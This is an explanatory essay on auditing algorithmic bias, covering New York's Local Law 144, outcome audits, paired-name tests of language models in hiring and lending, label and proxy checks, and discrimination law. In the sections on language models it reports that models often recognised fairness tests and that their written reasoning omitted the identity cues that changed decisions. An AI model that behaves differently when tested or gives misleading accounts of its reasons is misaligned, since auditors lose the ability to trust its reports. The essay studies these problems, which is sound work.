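DCWP's rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job by submitting the necessary information. Someone who decides not to apply after reading that software will assess her isn't a candidate, so the audit's figures leave her out. Suppose 100 qualified people in each group want a job. All 100 from group A apply and the tool selects 50. Only 40 from group B apply and the tool selects 20. The selection rate is 50% for both groups, but the tool selects half of the qualified people in group A who wanted the job and only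 a fifth of those in group B.

Local Law 144 could make this problem worse if it works as intended. Wright and colleagues explain that its supporters expected published audits and notices to help job seekers avoid tools they distrust. If the people a tool would score unfairly avoid it, its impact ratio may improve without any change to the tool.

An auditor can look for deterred applicants by counting abandoned applications, or by comparing the applicants with qualified people in the local labour market. Both are still counts of outcomes, but they need records from outside the tool, and they can't show why people stayed away. Low pay or a long commute might be just as likely an explanation as the software.

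### Outcomes that never happen

A lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the invented lender no longer has its full test results and sees repayment only for people its model approves. It knows that 390 of the 420 approved borrowers in group B repaid, but not how many of the 580 people it refused would have repaid.

If all 580 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, the model approved 390 of the group's 970 repayers, or 40%. If none would have, it approved all 390 repayers, or 100%. The same reasoning gives a range of 47% to 100% for group A. The true gap is 10 percentage points against group B, but the lender's records are consistent with any gap from 60 points against group B to 53 points against group A.

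An auditor can still report selection rates, and repayment rates among approved borrowers. Local Law 144 avoids the issue by requiring audits to cover only whom a tool selected or scored highly, not who could have done the job.

To find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, a lender can approve a few of them at random. If it lent to 50 of the 580 refused applicants in group B, about 18 would repay and 32 would not. From that sample it could estimate that the model approves between 58% and 75% of group B's repayers (the true figure is 65%). The same experiment would risk more serious harm in criminal justice, since a court would have to release people it considered dangerous. A cheaper option for lenders is to check whether refused applicants repaid a different lender, but people who found credit elsewhere may be more likely to repay than those who didn't.

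### Causes and remedies

Even an auditor who knows every outcome can't tell from the approvals alone how much of the lender's 10-point gap comes from the 60 wrong labels and how much comes from the postcode. The auditor also can't tell from them whether the lender should correct its records or retrain the model without postcodes.

An impact ratio is even less informative. A commenter on New York City's draft rule complained that the calculation equates bias with any difference between groups. Local Law 144 gives employers no guidance on what to do about a low ratio.

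An outcome audit is useful even though it can't locate the source of a bias. *Fairness and Machine Learning* similarly treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that might alert people to a discriminatory system. An auditor can also test a remedy without understanding the cause, by making a change and measuring the outcomes again, but she needs other evidence to choose a promising change.

### Is bias between groups the right question?

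Narayanan objects more broadly that bias audits have become a ritual with too narrow a focus. Even if COMPAS had no racial disparity, he argues, people would still disagree about whether a state may detain someone for a crime that person hasn't committed. He also argues that a person whom a system wrongly accuses of welfare fraud needs an explanation and a way to appeal, whatever the error rates for her group.

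His main complaint about hiring tools is that nobody checks whether they work. As far as he knows, no vendor has allowed an independent audit of whether its software predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, it gave much higher scores to the same video after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool could make this mistake equally often for every group and still pass a bias audit.

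If the invented lender replaced its model with a coin toss, it would approve about 500 people in each group, including about 300 of the 600 who would repay. Selection rates, error rates and repayment rates would then be equal across the groups. The lender would meet every criterion that its real model fails, while turning away half of the people who would have repaid.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit may give an unfair objective a seal of approval if it begins after an organisation has chosen what to predict.

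Narayanan concedes that scrutiny of bias has brought changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased by gender. Much of his evidence comes from measuring outcomes, including the bail decisions in Kentucky and the scores for the altered videos. His argument is strongest against treating equal results as sufficient. Auditors could address part of it by reporting how often a tool is right as well as whether it is equally right for each group, which would expose a tool that is no more accurate than a coin toss. But counting decisions cannot show whether an employer should make call-centre applicants pop virtual balloons to get an interview.

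## What is learned by changing one attribute of an applicant and asking again?

An outcome audit compares different people, so a gap between groups may come from differences in their applications. A paired test, like the one with Emily's and Lakisha's résumés, removes those differences. If the decisions still differ systematically, the signal of race or sex is the cause.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later study by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, who sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers in each pair differed in race or sex but were similar in age and education, wore similar clothes and followed a script. Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for White men.

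That study took extensive training and regular debriefs. Software is much easier to test, because an auditor can submit the same application thousands of times under different names.

### Running the test on a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen of them in four steps:

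1. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all.
2. They gave one profile in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and kept education, work history, age and sex the same.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview.
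4. They counted the pairs in which the two profiles received different answers.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named profile does. Then:

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the names made no difference on balance, χ² would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty.

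| Model | Yes to White name only (b) | Yes to Black name only (c) | Gap in percentage points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.1, favouring White names | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0, favouring Black names | 143 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.1, favouring Black names | 0.6 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. The thirteen later models either favoured Black names, by at most 3 points, or showed no clear gap.

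A gap near zero can hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its changes nearly cancelled out. Many of them may have nothing to do with race, since any new name might change the decision in a borderline case. An auditor could check by adding pairs in which both names are distinctively White. Someone who loses an interview because of a change of name has reason to complain of arbitrary treatment, even if neither group loses overall.

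### What the gap estimates

A paired test estimates the average effect of a signal on decisions about the applications the auditor wrote. It doesn't estimate the disparity among real applicants, who differ in schools, addresses and work histories as well as names. An employer using Llama-3.1-8B might still interview a smaller share of its Black applicants than of its White applicants.

The auditor must also decide what to hold constant. Ayres and Siegelman gave their testers the same clothes and script, so if dealers also penalised styles of dress or behaviour that they associated with Black customers, the $1,100 would not include that penalty. *Testing discrimination in practice* suggests that such designs give a lower bound on discrimination.

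Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects measuring discrimination as a "treatment effect of race". She argues that calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it, so finding a causal effect can't settle whether the word applies. One also needs an account of the social practices that make up a racial category, and a moral theory of what fairness requires given those practices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, and that if those researchers are right, studies of that effect could establish or discredit claims in court.

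The objection is a good reason not to treat a zero gap as proof of fairness, but a weaker reason to give up paired tests. Few people need a theory of race to object when an employer calls Emily and ignores Lakisha, and Kohler-Hausmann herself values paired tests because they trigger this strong and valid moral intuition.

### Does a name isolate race?

Names signal class as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening models, cites research by Gaddis which found that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group when highly educated mothers in that group choose it than when less educated mothers do. An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly may therefore also signal a poorer background. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring, lending and medical triage, acknowledges that its names do not isolate race for Hispanic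 applicants.

If a model rejects Lakisha because it associates her name with poverty, she is no better off than if it had rejected her for her race. But the remedy may be different, and a test that uses other names may give a different result.

Adding more cues makes the signal stronger and harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Besides names, titles and pronouns, they added descriptions that fit stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They had five models estimate salaries in the roles of an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

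The researchers then tested the cues separately on 300 résumés, using four models in both roles. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations, but the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Without this second experiment, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

Models also fail to recognise some signals of an applicant's group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group. The models recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions of the applicant at least 98% of the time but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

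### Adding realistic details

The rest of the prompt can affect the result as much as the name does. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real IT résumés, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, the gaps were about 2 points or less.

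They then added details that an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

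Across these realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and by up to 15 for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it.

A later study of newer models, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference. To check their method, they also planted artificial disparities in the data. The method reliably detected disparities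 of a quarter of a standard deviation or more, but not ones much smaller than that.

The two studies are compatible. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so their experiment is closer to the simple test that Karvonen and Marks's models also passed. Neither study shows whether the newer models would still treat applicants equally if the prompt included a page about company culture.

Another risk is that models recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked the four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't prove that they adjusted their behaviour because they recognised a test. Vohra and Ravikiran got more informative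 rankings by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models volunteered that this was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

### Does the model's written reasoning reveal the bias?

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in settings where they had already measured a significant gap. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a factor. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no such case.

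One of the 63 résumés described a military career in information technology. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills, but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and rewrites each application to add or remove them. The program flags any attribute that shifts decisions but that the tested model cites in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. On Karvonen and Marks's résumés, the program found unmentioned gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and of candidates with Black-sounding names.

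It also found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. However, automatic rewriting can produce unusual applicants. The applicant in that pair was a "Miguel Garcia" with a Hindu affiliation, and such an unusual combination might affect the decision by itself.

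A model's response can also mention race when race didn't affect the decision. On one race-related attribute, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that when Grok's responses mentioned demographics in loan decisions, they dismissed them as irrelevant. A mention of race in the reasoning gives an auditor a lead, but the auditor needs a paired test whether or not race is mentioned.

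### Removing race and gender from the activations

Since instructions not to discriminate had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried altering the models' activations. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for texts that signal one group and for texts that signal the other. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gives a direction u that tracks the attribute. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. They then changed each new set of activations v as follows:

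v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Suppose the average is 4 for texts that signal a White person and 2 for texts that signal a Black person, so b is 3. Applications that measure 3.8 and 2.1 both move to 3. The rest of the network then receives the same value along this direction for every applicant.

This edit, applied to both race and gender, cut every gap in the realistic settings to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It's impressive that the directions worked on real résumés, because they came from a separate set of short, invented scenarios.

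The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. The correction of bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for such changes, cannot explain all of this rise. Moving two groups to a common rate between their old rates shifts the average by at most half the gap, or 7.5 points even for a 15-point gap, so the edit must also have made that model more lenient.

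Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line about an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates with ties to Howard or Morehouse. The researchers acknowledge that a college may signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when they removed the race direction, which they had derived from names. This evidence is only suggestive, because names also signal class, and the direction may have captured some of that.

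### Changing the question or the order of the answers

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, three separate questions about each of 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Women were 14% more likely than men to be hired and generally received higher ratings, but most of the models offered them less money. Salary estimates also favoured men in Keita and colleagues' study, while interview decisions favoured women in Karvonen and Marks's. An auditor who asks only about hiring may therefore report the opposite bias from one who asks only about pay, and both reports can be accurate.

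Standard audit tools also give conflicting results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tools on ten leading models. For age bias, one tool that forces the model to choose showed a preference for younger candidates, while another such tool showed a correction against the stereotype.

The order of the answer options can make a model look prejudiced. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested twelve models for automated decisions. One question describes a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood and asks which group uses drugs, though the text gives no answer. One model, Laya, chose "poor people" with probability 0.83 when that option came first. With the options swapped, it chose "rich people" with probability 0.84. An auditor who used only the first order would have reported a bias against the poor.

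Swapping the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers, depending on the model and topic. In a yes-or-no test, Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to nearly every question, so it seemed to identify the more stereotypical of two sentences every time in one order and 0.5% of the time in the other.

The remedy for order effects is to ask every question in both orders and compare the results. A real preference remains when the order is reversed. For example, gpt-oss-20B picked the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 0.83 in one order and 0.81 in the other. Those questions were about social groups in general, not job applications, but order can affect hiring tests too. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect they measured, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

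Letting a model decline to answer can hide bias. The commercial model Jev declined 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, so its bias scores were close to zero. Yet when asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to the judge and none to the cook. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that its probabilities favoured the stereotypical answer in all eleven categories they tested. This bias could matter to an employer whose system has to choose someone.

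### Testing the wrong output

Changing one attribute of an application reveals little if the auditor measures the wrong response. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) studied the use of language models to summarise résumés for a hiring manager. They generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference version. For each of the five models tested, the scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups.

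Llama-2-7B had the highest scores, and an employer might have chosen it on that basis alone. But when a second language model played the hiring manager and read Llama's summaries of identical résumés, it selected White candidates for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic ones. To see which model was responsible, the researchers had Llama summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The gap shrank considerably, so most of the bias came from the summaries.

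Another model described "John Harris" at greater length and more positively than "Diego Hernandez" when summarizing the same résumé. The Harris summary scored worse on ROUGE, but only Harris got the interview. Zollo and colleagues recommend also comparing the summaries' tone, length and mention of traits the job requires. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama on these measures, and its gap in interviews was below 2%. The experiment shows that equal summary scores don't guarantee equal interview rates, though the manager was simulated and a human one might react differently.

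Tests can also be too short to show how a model behaves in a longer conversation. When the researchers tried to provoke offensive replies about gay people, Gemma-2-9B did better than Gemma-2-2B on isolated questions but worse when the same questions came in the middle of a conversation about mathematics or health.

### Harms that paired tests catch and miss

Paired tests are best at catching a system that responds directly to a name, a pronoun or another signal of a protected attribute. The auditor assigns the signal, so she doesn't need to know the race or sex of real applicants, information that many of New York's audits lacked. She also doesn't need to know who would have repaid a loan. She can test a system before anyone applies and write as many applications as she likes for a group too small to appear in ordinary statistics.

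Suppose the invented lender's model receives neither the applicant's name nor their group. An auditor who changes only those facts will find no difference in its decisions, even though the model approves 75% of group A's repayers and 65% of group B's. If she also changes the postcode, she can measure its effect, but she then has to argue about whether the postcode is a stand-in for the group or a legitimate fact about risk. She also can't detect the 60 repayers whom the lender's records list as defaulters. If the model was trained on errors like these, it applies the same faulty rule to both applications in a pair.

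An organisation can hide the attribute on some real applications instead of inventing applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes experiments in which journal editors randomly decided whether reviewers would see the names of a paper's authors. An employer could do the same with names on job applications and compare the results for each group. This would show how much hiding names helps real applicants, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a postcode left on the form.

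## What does examining the data reveal?

An auditor who examines the invented lender's records can find the 60 repayers listed as defaulters, whom a paired test can't uncover. She can also check whether the records cover the people the lender will judge, whether "repaid" is a sensible thing to predict, and how well a postcode reveals someone's group. She can make most of these checks before anyone trains a model.

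### Who is in the records?

An auditor checks representation by comparing each group's share of the training records with its share of the people the system will evaluate. If women make up 33% of the records and 50% of future applicants, the records under-represent them by 17 percentage points. Choosing the right population for comparison is harder than calculating the gap.

Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, argue that audits go badly wrong without this comparison. In their example, an employer hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet the employer has hired 50 men and one woman. Comparing the candidates with the local workforce would show that women are underrepresented among them and prompt the auditor to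 ask why so few applied.

They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. To repair its reputation, the company accepts men and women at equal rates. A model trained on its decisions will learn to apply a higher standard to women, but this won't show in the model's selection rates. The shortage of women in the records is one of the few warning signs.

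The researchers tried their method on Adult, a standard research dataset drawn from the 1994 US census and used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained decision trees on it and compared their audit with New York City's calculation and two software toolkits. The city's calculation gave women an impact ratio of about 0.36. The researchers' audit also showed that the records over-represent men and White people, and that the gap between men and women was larger in the labels (19 percentage points) than in the model's predictions (16 points). They concluded that nobody should train a model on these data without first justifying the disparities.

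Adult does over-represent men and White people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) puts women at 33.2% of its records and non-White people at 14.5%. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared records from 1994 with a recent census, so some of the shortage of non-White people may reflect later changes in the population. A national census would also be a poor benchmark for a hospital that recruits nurses in one city. Two of the paper's three authors work for Eticas.ai, which develops audit software based on this approach. On Adult, measuring outcomes also revealed a problem, since a ratio of 0.36 is alarming by any standard, and the data checks suggested where the gap might come from.

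### Are the labels equally accurate?

Group B has 600 repayers, but the lender's records show only 540. The model approved 390 repayers, none of them among the 60 with wrong labels. The share of group B's repayers who get a loan therefore depends on which labels the auditor uses:

with the true labels: 390 ÷ 600 = 65%

with the lender's labels: 390 ÷ 540 = 72.2%

Group A's figure is 75% either way, so the equal opportunity gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.8. The z-score falls from 3.8 to 1.1, so an auditor who trusted the records would probably attribute the remaining gap to chance.

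A model that learns from wrong labels tends to reject people like those the labels misdescribe, and a test that uses the same labels then counts those rejections as correct. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) warn that biased labels are likely to go undetected when the training and test data share them.

The most direct check is to compare a sample of labels with independent evidence. Suppose the auditor picks 100 recorded defaulters at random from each group and reads their bank statements. Group B has 460 recorded defaulters, of whom 60 (13%) actually repaid, so she should find about 13 errors in group B's sample and none in group A's. From this sample she could estimate only that group B has roughly 30 to 90 wrong labels, but she would know that its records are less accurate than group A's. She should also sample the recorded repayers,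 in case some of them actually defaulted.

When no independent evidence exists, Ceccon and colleagues suggest looking for signs of bad labels in the dataset itself. The auditor trains a model on the labels and measures its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. She then calculates:

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC within A − AUC within B) + (AUC for A's repayers and B's defaulters − AUC for B's repayers and A's defaulters)]

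If some of group B's "defaulters" are really repayers, the model will be less able to tell group B's repayers and defaulters apart, and the result will rise. When the researchers deliberately reversed labels, it rose on nearly every dataset they tried, though barely on the COMPAS data. But a high result doesn't prove that labels are wrong. A group with short credit histories may be harder to predict even if every label is correct, and the researchers concede that it may be impossible to tell from the data which situation applies.

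### Does the label stand for the right thing?

A label can be accurate and still be a poor substitute for what the decision is meant to serve, as when arrests stand in for crime or detected cases for welfare fraud. The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that helps hospitals choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

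The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It based the prediction on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The researchers obtained scores, claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The software would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, these averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia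 than White patients with the same score.

This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care. Software that predicted cost perfectly would still have underestimated Black patients' needs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reproduces the pattern with simulated data. As the labels became more biased, the model's predictions still matched them but moved further from the true labels.

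To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe that increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the swap used patients' actual conditions, which are unavailable when a model makes its predictions. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. This smaller increase, still nearly a doubling, is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

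The researchers exposed the flaw by measuring outcomes, comparing the software's scores with patients' later health. This worked because they had better health data than an auditor who looked only at costs. But an auditor could also have found the $1,801 gap without seeing any scores, by comparing the costs of equally ill patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it changed the label to a mixture of health and cost but kept the same inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

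Changing the label made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients. In the researchers' experiments, the patients flagged by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those flagged by the model trained on chronic conditions. A hospital that mainly wants to find those expensive patients would have a reason to prefer the cost model. Someone therefore has to decide what the programme is for before an auditor can judge whether the label is right.

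### How much do permitted facts reveal?

Ceccon and colleagues tested how well the permitted facts predict a protected attribute by training a second model to guess the attribute from everything else in the records. An AUC of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it always ranks members of the group above non-members. The second model guessed sex with an AUC of 0.93 on Adult and reached 0.998 on a set of chest X-rays. Race in the COMPAS data was harder to guess, with an AUC of 0.69.

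An average measure such as AUC can hide a fact that reveals the group of only a few people. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants in the lender's test data live in one district, and all 100 belong to group B. Knowing that an applicant lives there is enough to identify their group. But the AUC for "lives in this district" is only 0.55, because the fact is nearly useless for the other 1,900 applicants.

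Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking for the most revealing value instead of the average. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender. In this test, a fact is a proxy if, among people with some value of it, the group's share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all the records, and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration. For the lender, π is 0.5 and T is 0.95, so the district fails the test. For a group that makes up 3% of the records, T is only 0.37. With a fixed threshold of 95%, protecting a small group would require far stronger evidence than protecting a large one.

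On the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. A common measure of average association performed worse on race, linking Asian and Pacific Islander people more strongly with the birthplace "United States" than with "China", "India" or "Vietnam".

The test examines one fact at a time, so it can miss a combination of facts that reveals someone's group. The organisation also chooses B, so a lender that wants to keep a profitable variable can set B high. Even a clear proxy isn't proof of discrimination, because the model might ignore it or the fact might be a legitimate measure of risk. Credit scores differ between groups, for example, and lenders widely regard them as acceptable.

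Sharma also trained a program to alter a revealing fact, rather than delete it, so that it carries less information about the group. In simulations where the fact was a strong predictor, altering it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

### Do data measurements predict a model's disparities?

Ceccon and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging training data. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then trained a model and tested it on undamaged records. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in percentage points for four of their eight comparisons.

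| Data and disadvantaged group | No damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels reversed | 80% of favourable labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women) | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Chest X-rays (women) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Employment records (non-White people) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Reversing a fifth of the favourable labels for women in the Adult dataset did as much damage as removing every woman from the training data. Under-representation mattered much less than its prominence in fairness debates suggests. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, Adult (women) and the X-rays.

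The strength of the proxies helps explain why wrong labels did much more harm in some datasets than in others. In Adult and the X-ray data, the proxies strongly predict who belongs to the disadvantaged group, so the model learns to lower its predictions for that group in particular. In the COMPAS and employment data, the proxies are weaker, and the wrong labels lower the model's predictions for everyone. An auditor should therefore be more worried by unreliable labels and strong proxies together than by either alone.

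The researchers also suggest that when some labels are wrong, leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better than including it. The evidence is thin, since most of the differences were well within the variation between repeated runs. The "undamaged" records may also have contained biased labels, so the experiments measure the effect of adding bias to any bias already present.

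Other studies suggest that representation matters more. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that training on a balanced set of faces cut the largest racial gap in true positive rates by more than half. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and Cheplygina (2026) found that adding male patients to the training data improved results for men, but that younger patients got the best results whatever the mix of ages. Representation probably matters most when the pattern a model must learn differs between groups, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of pregnant patients. If income depends on education in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn the relationship from data on either group.

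An earlier study, *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024), tested whether the gap between groups in the training labels tracks the gap in the model's predictions, using four types of model and 50 random samples of each dataset. The two gaps mostly rose and fell together when the samples differed considerably from one another, but the relationship largely disappeared when the samples were nearly the same. A lender could therefore use the label gap as a quick check for changes in its data, but not to forecast how large the model's gap will be. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, likewise argues that no theory yet lets developers predict a model's behaviour from the characteristics of its data.

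### Bias that enters after the data

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a model that showed more bias than its training data, which Shome and colleagues considered unlikely. The model, a logistic regression that produces simple scores, amplified the racial disparity in the COMPAS data by 20.58%. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) adds that a dataset with low bias scores can still produce an unfair model if the model's design or training introduces bias, and that a developer can sometimes train a fair model on a biased dataset by giving some records more weight.

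The threshold can also create a gap that no data check would detect. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, including 500 repayers in each group. The lender then raises the threshold to 0.7, and the number of approved repayers falls to 450 in group A and 390 in group B. The training records, labels and postcodes have not changed, but the equal opportunity gap has grown from zero to 10 points.

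The training data also cannot show what people will do with a score. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the software's bias.

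## Should discrimination law test the inputs or the outcomes?

An audit of the invented lender could find unequal approval rates, 60 wrong labels and a postcode that reveals applicants' groups. A court would have to decide which, if any, makes the lender liable. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing each input statistically and banning any that fails. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) argues that machine learning has made scrutiny of inputs obsolete and that regulators should test the prices an algorithm produces.

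Both start from the American doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court set out for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A worker must first show that a practice burdens a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally valid practice that discriminates less. Bartlett and colleagues build their test on the second step, which concerns why the employer relies on a piece of information.

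### How the Input Accountability Test works

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a prison system required officers to meet a minimum height and weight, which put women at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court accepted that the job called for strength, but the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength officers needed. The Court said the prison system could have tested strength directly.

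Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into four steps:

1. Name the target, meaning the quality the organisation is looking for, and check that the law accepts it as a business necessity.
2. Use past records to run a regression that predicts the input from the target: height = α × strength + ε. The residual, ε, is the part of a person's height that strength doesn't explain.
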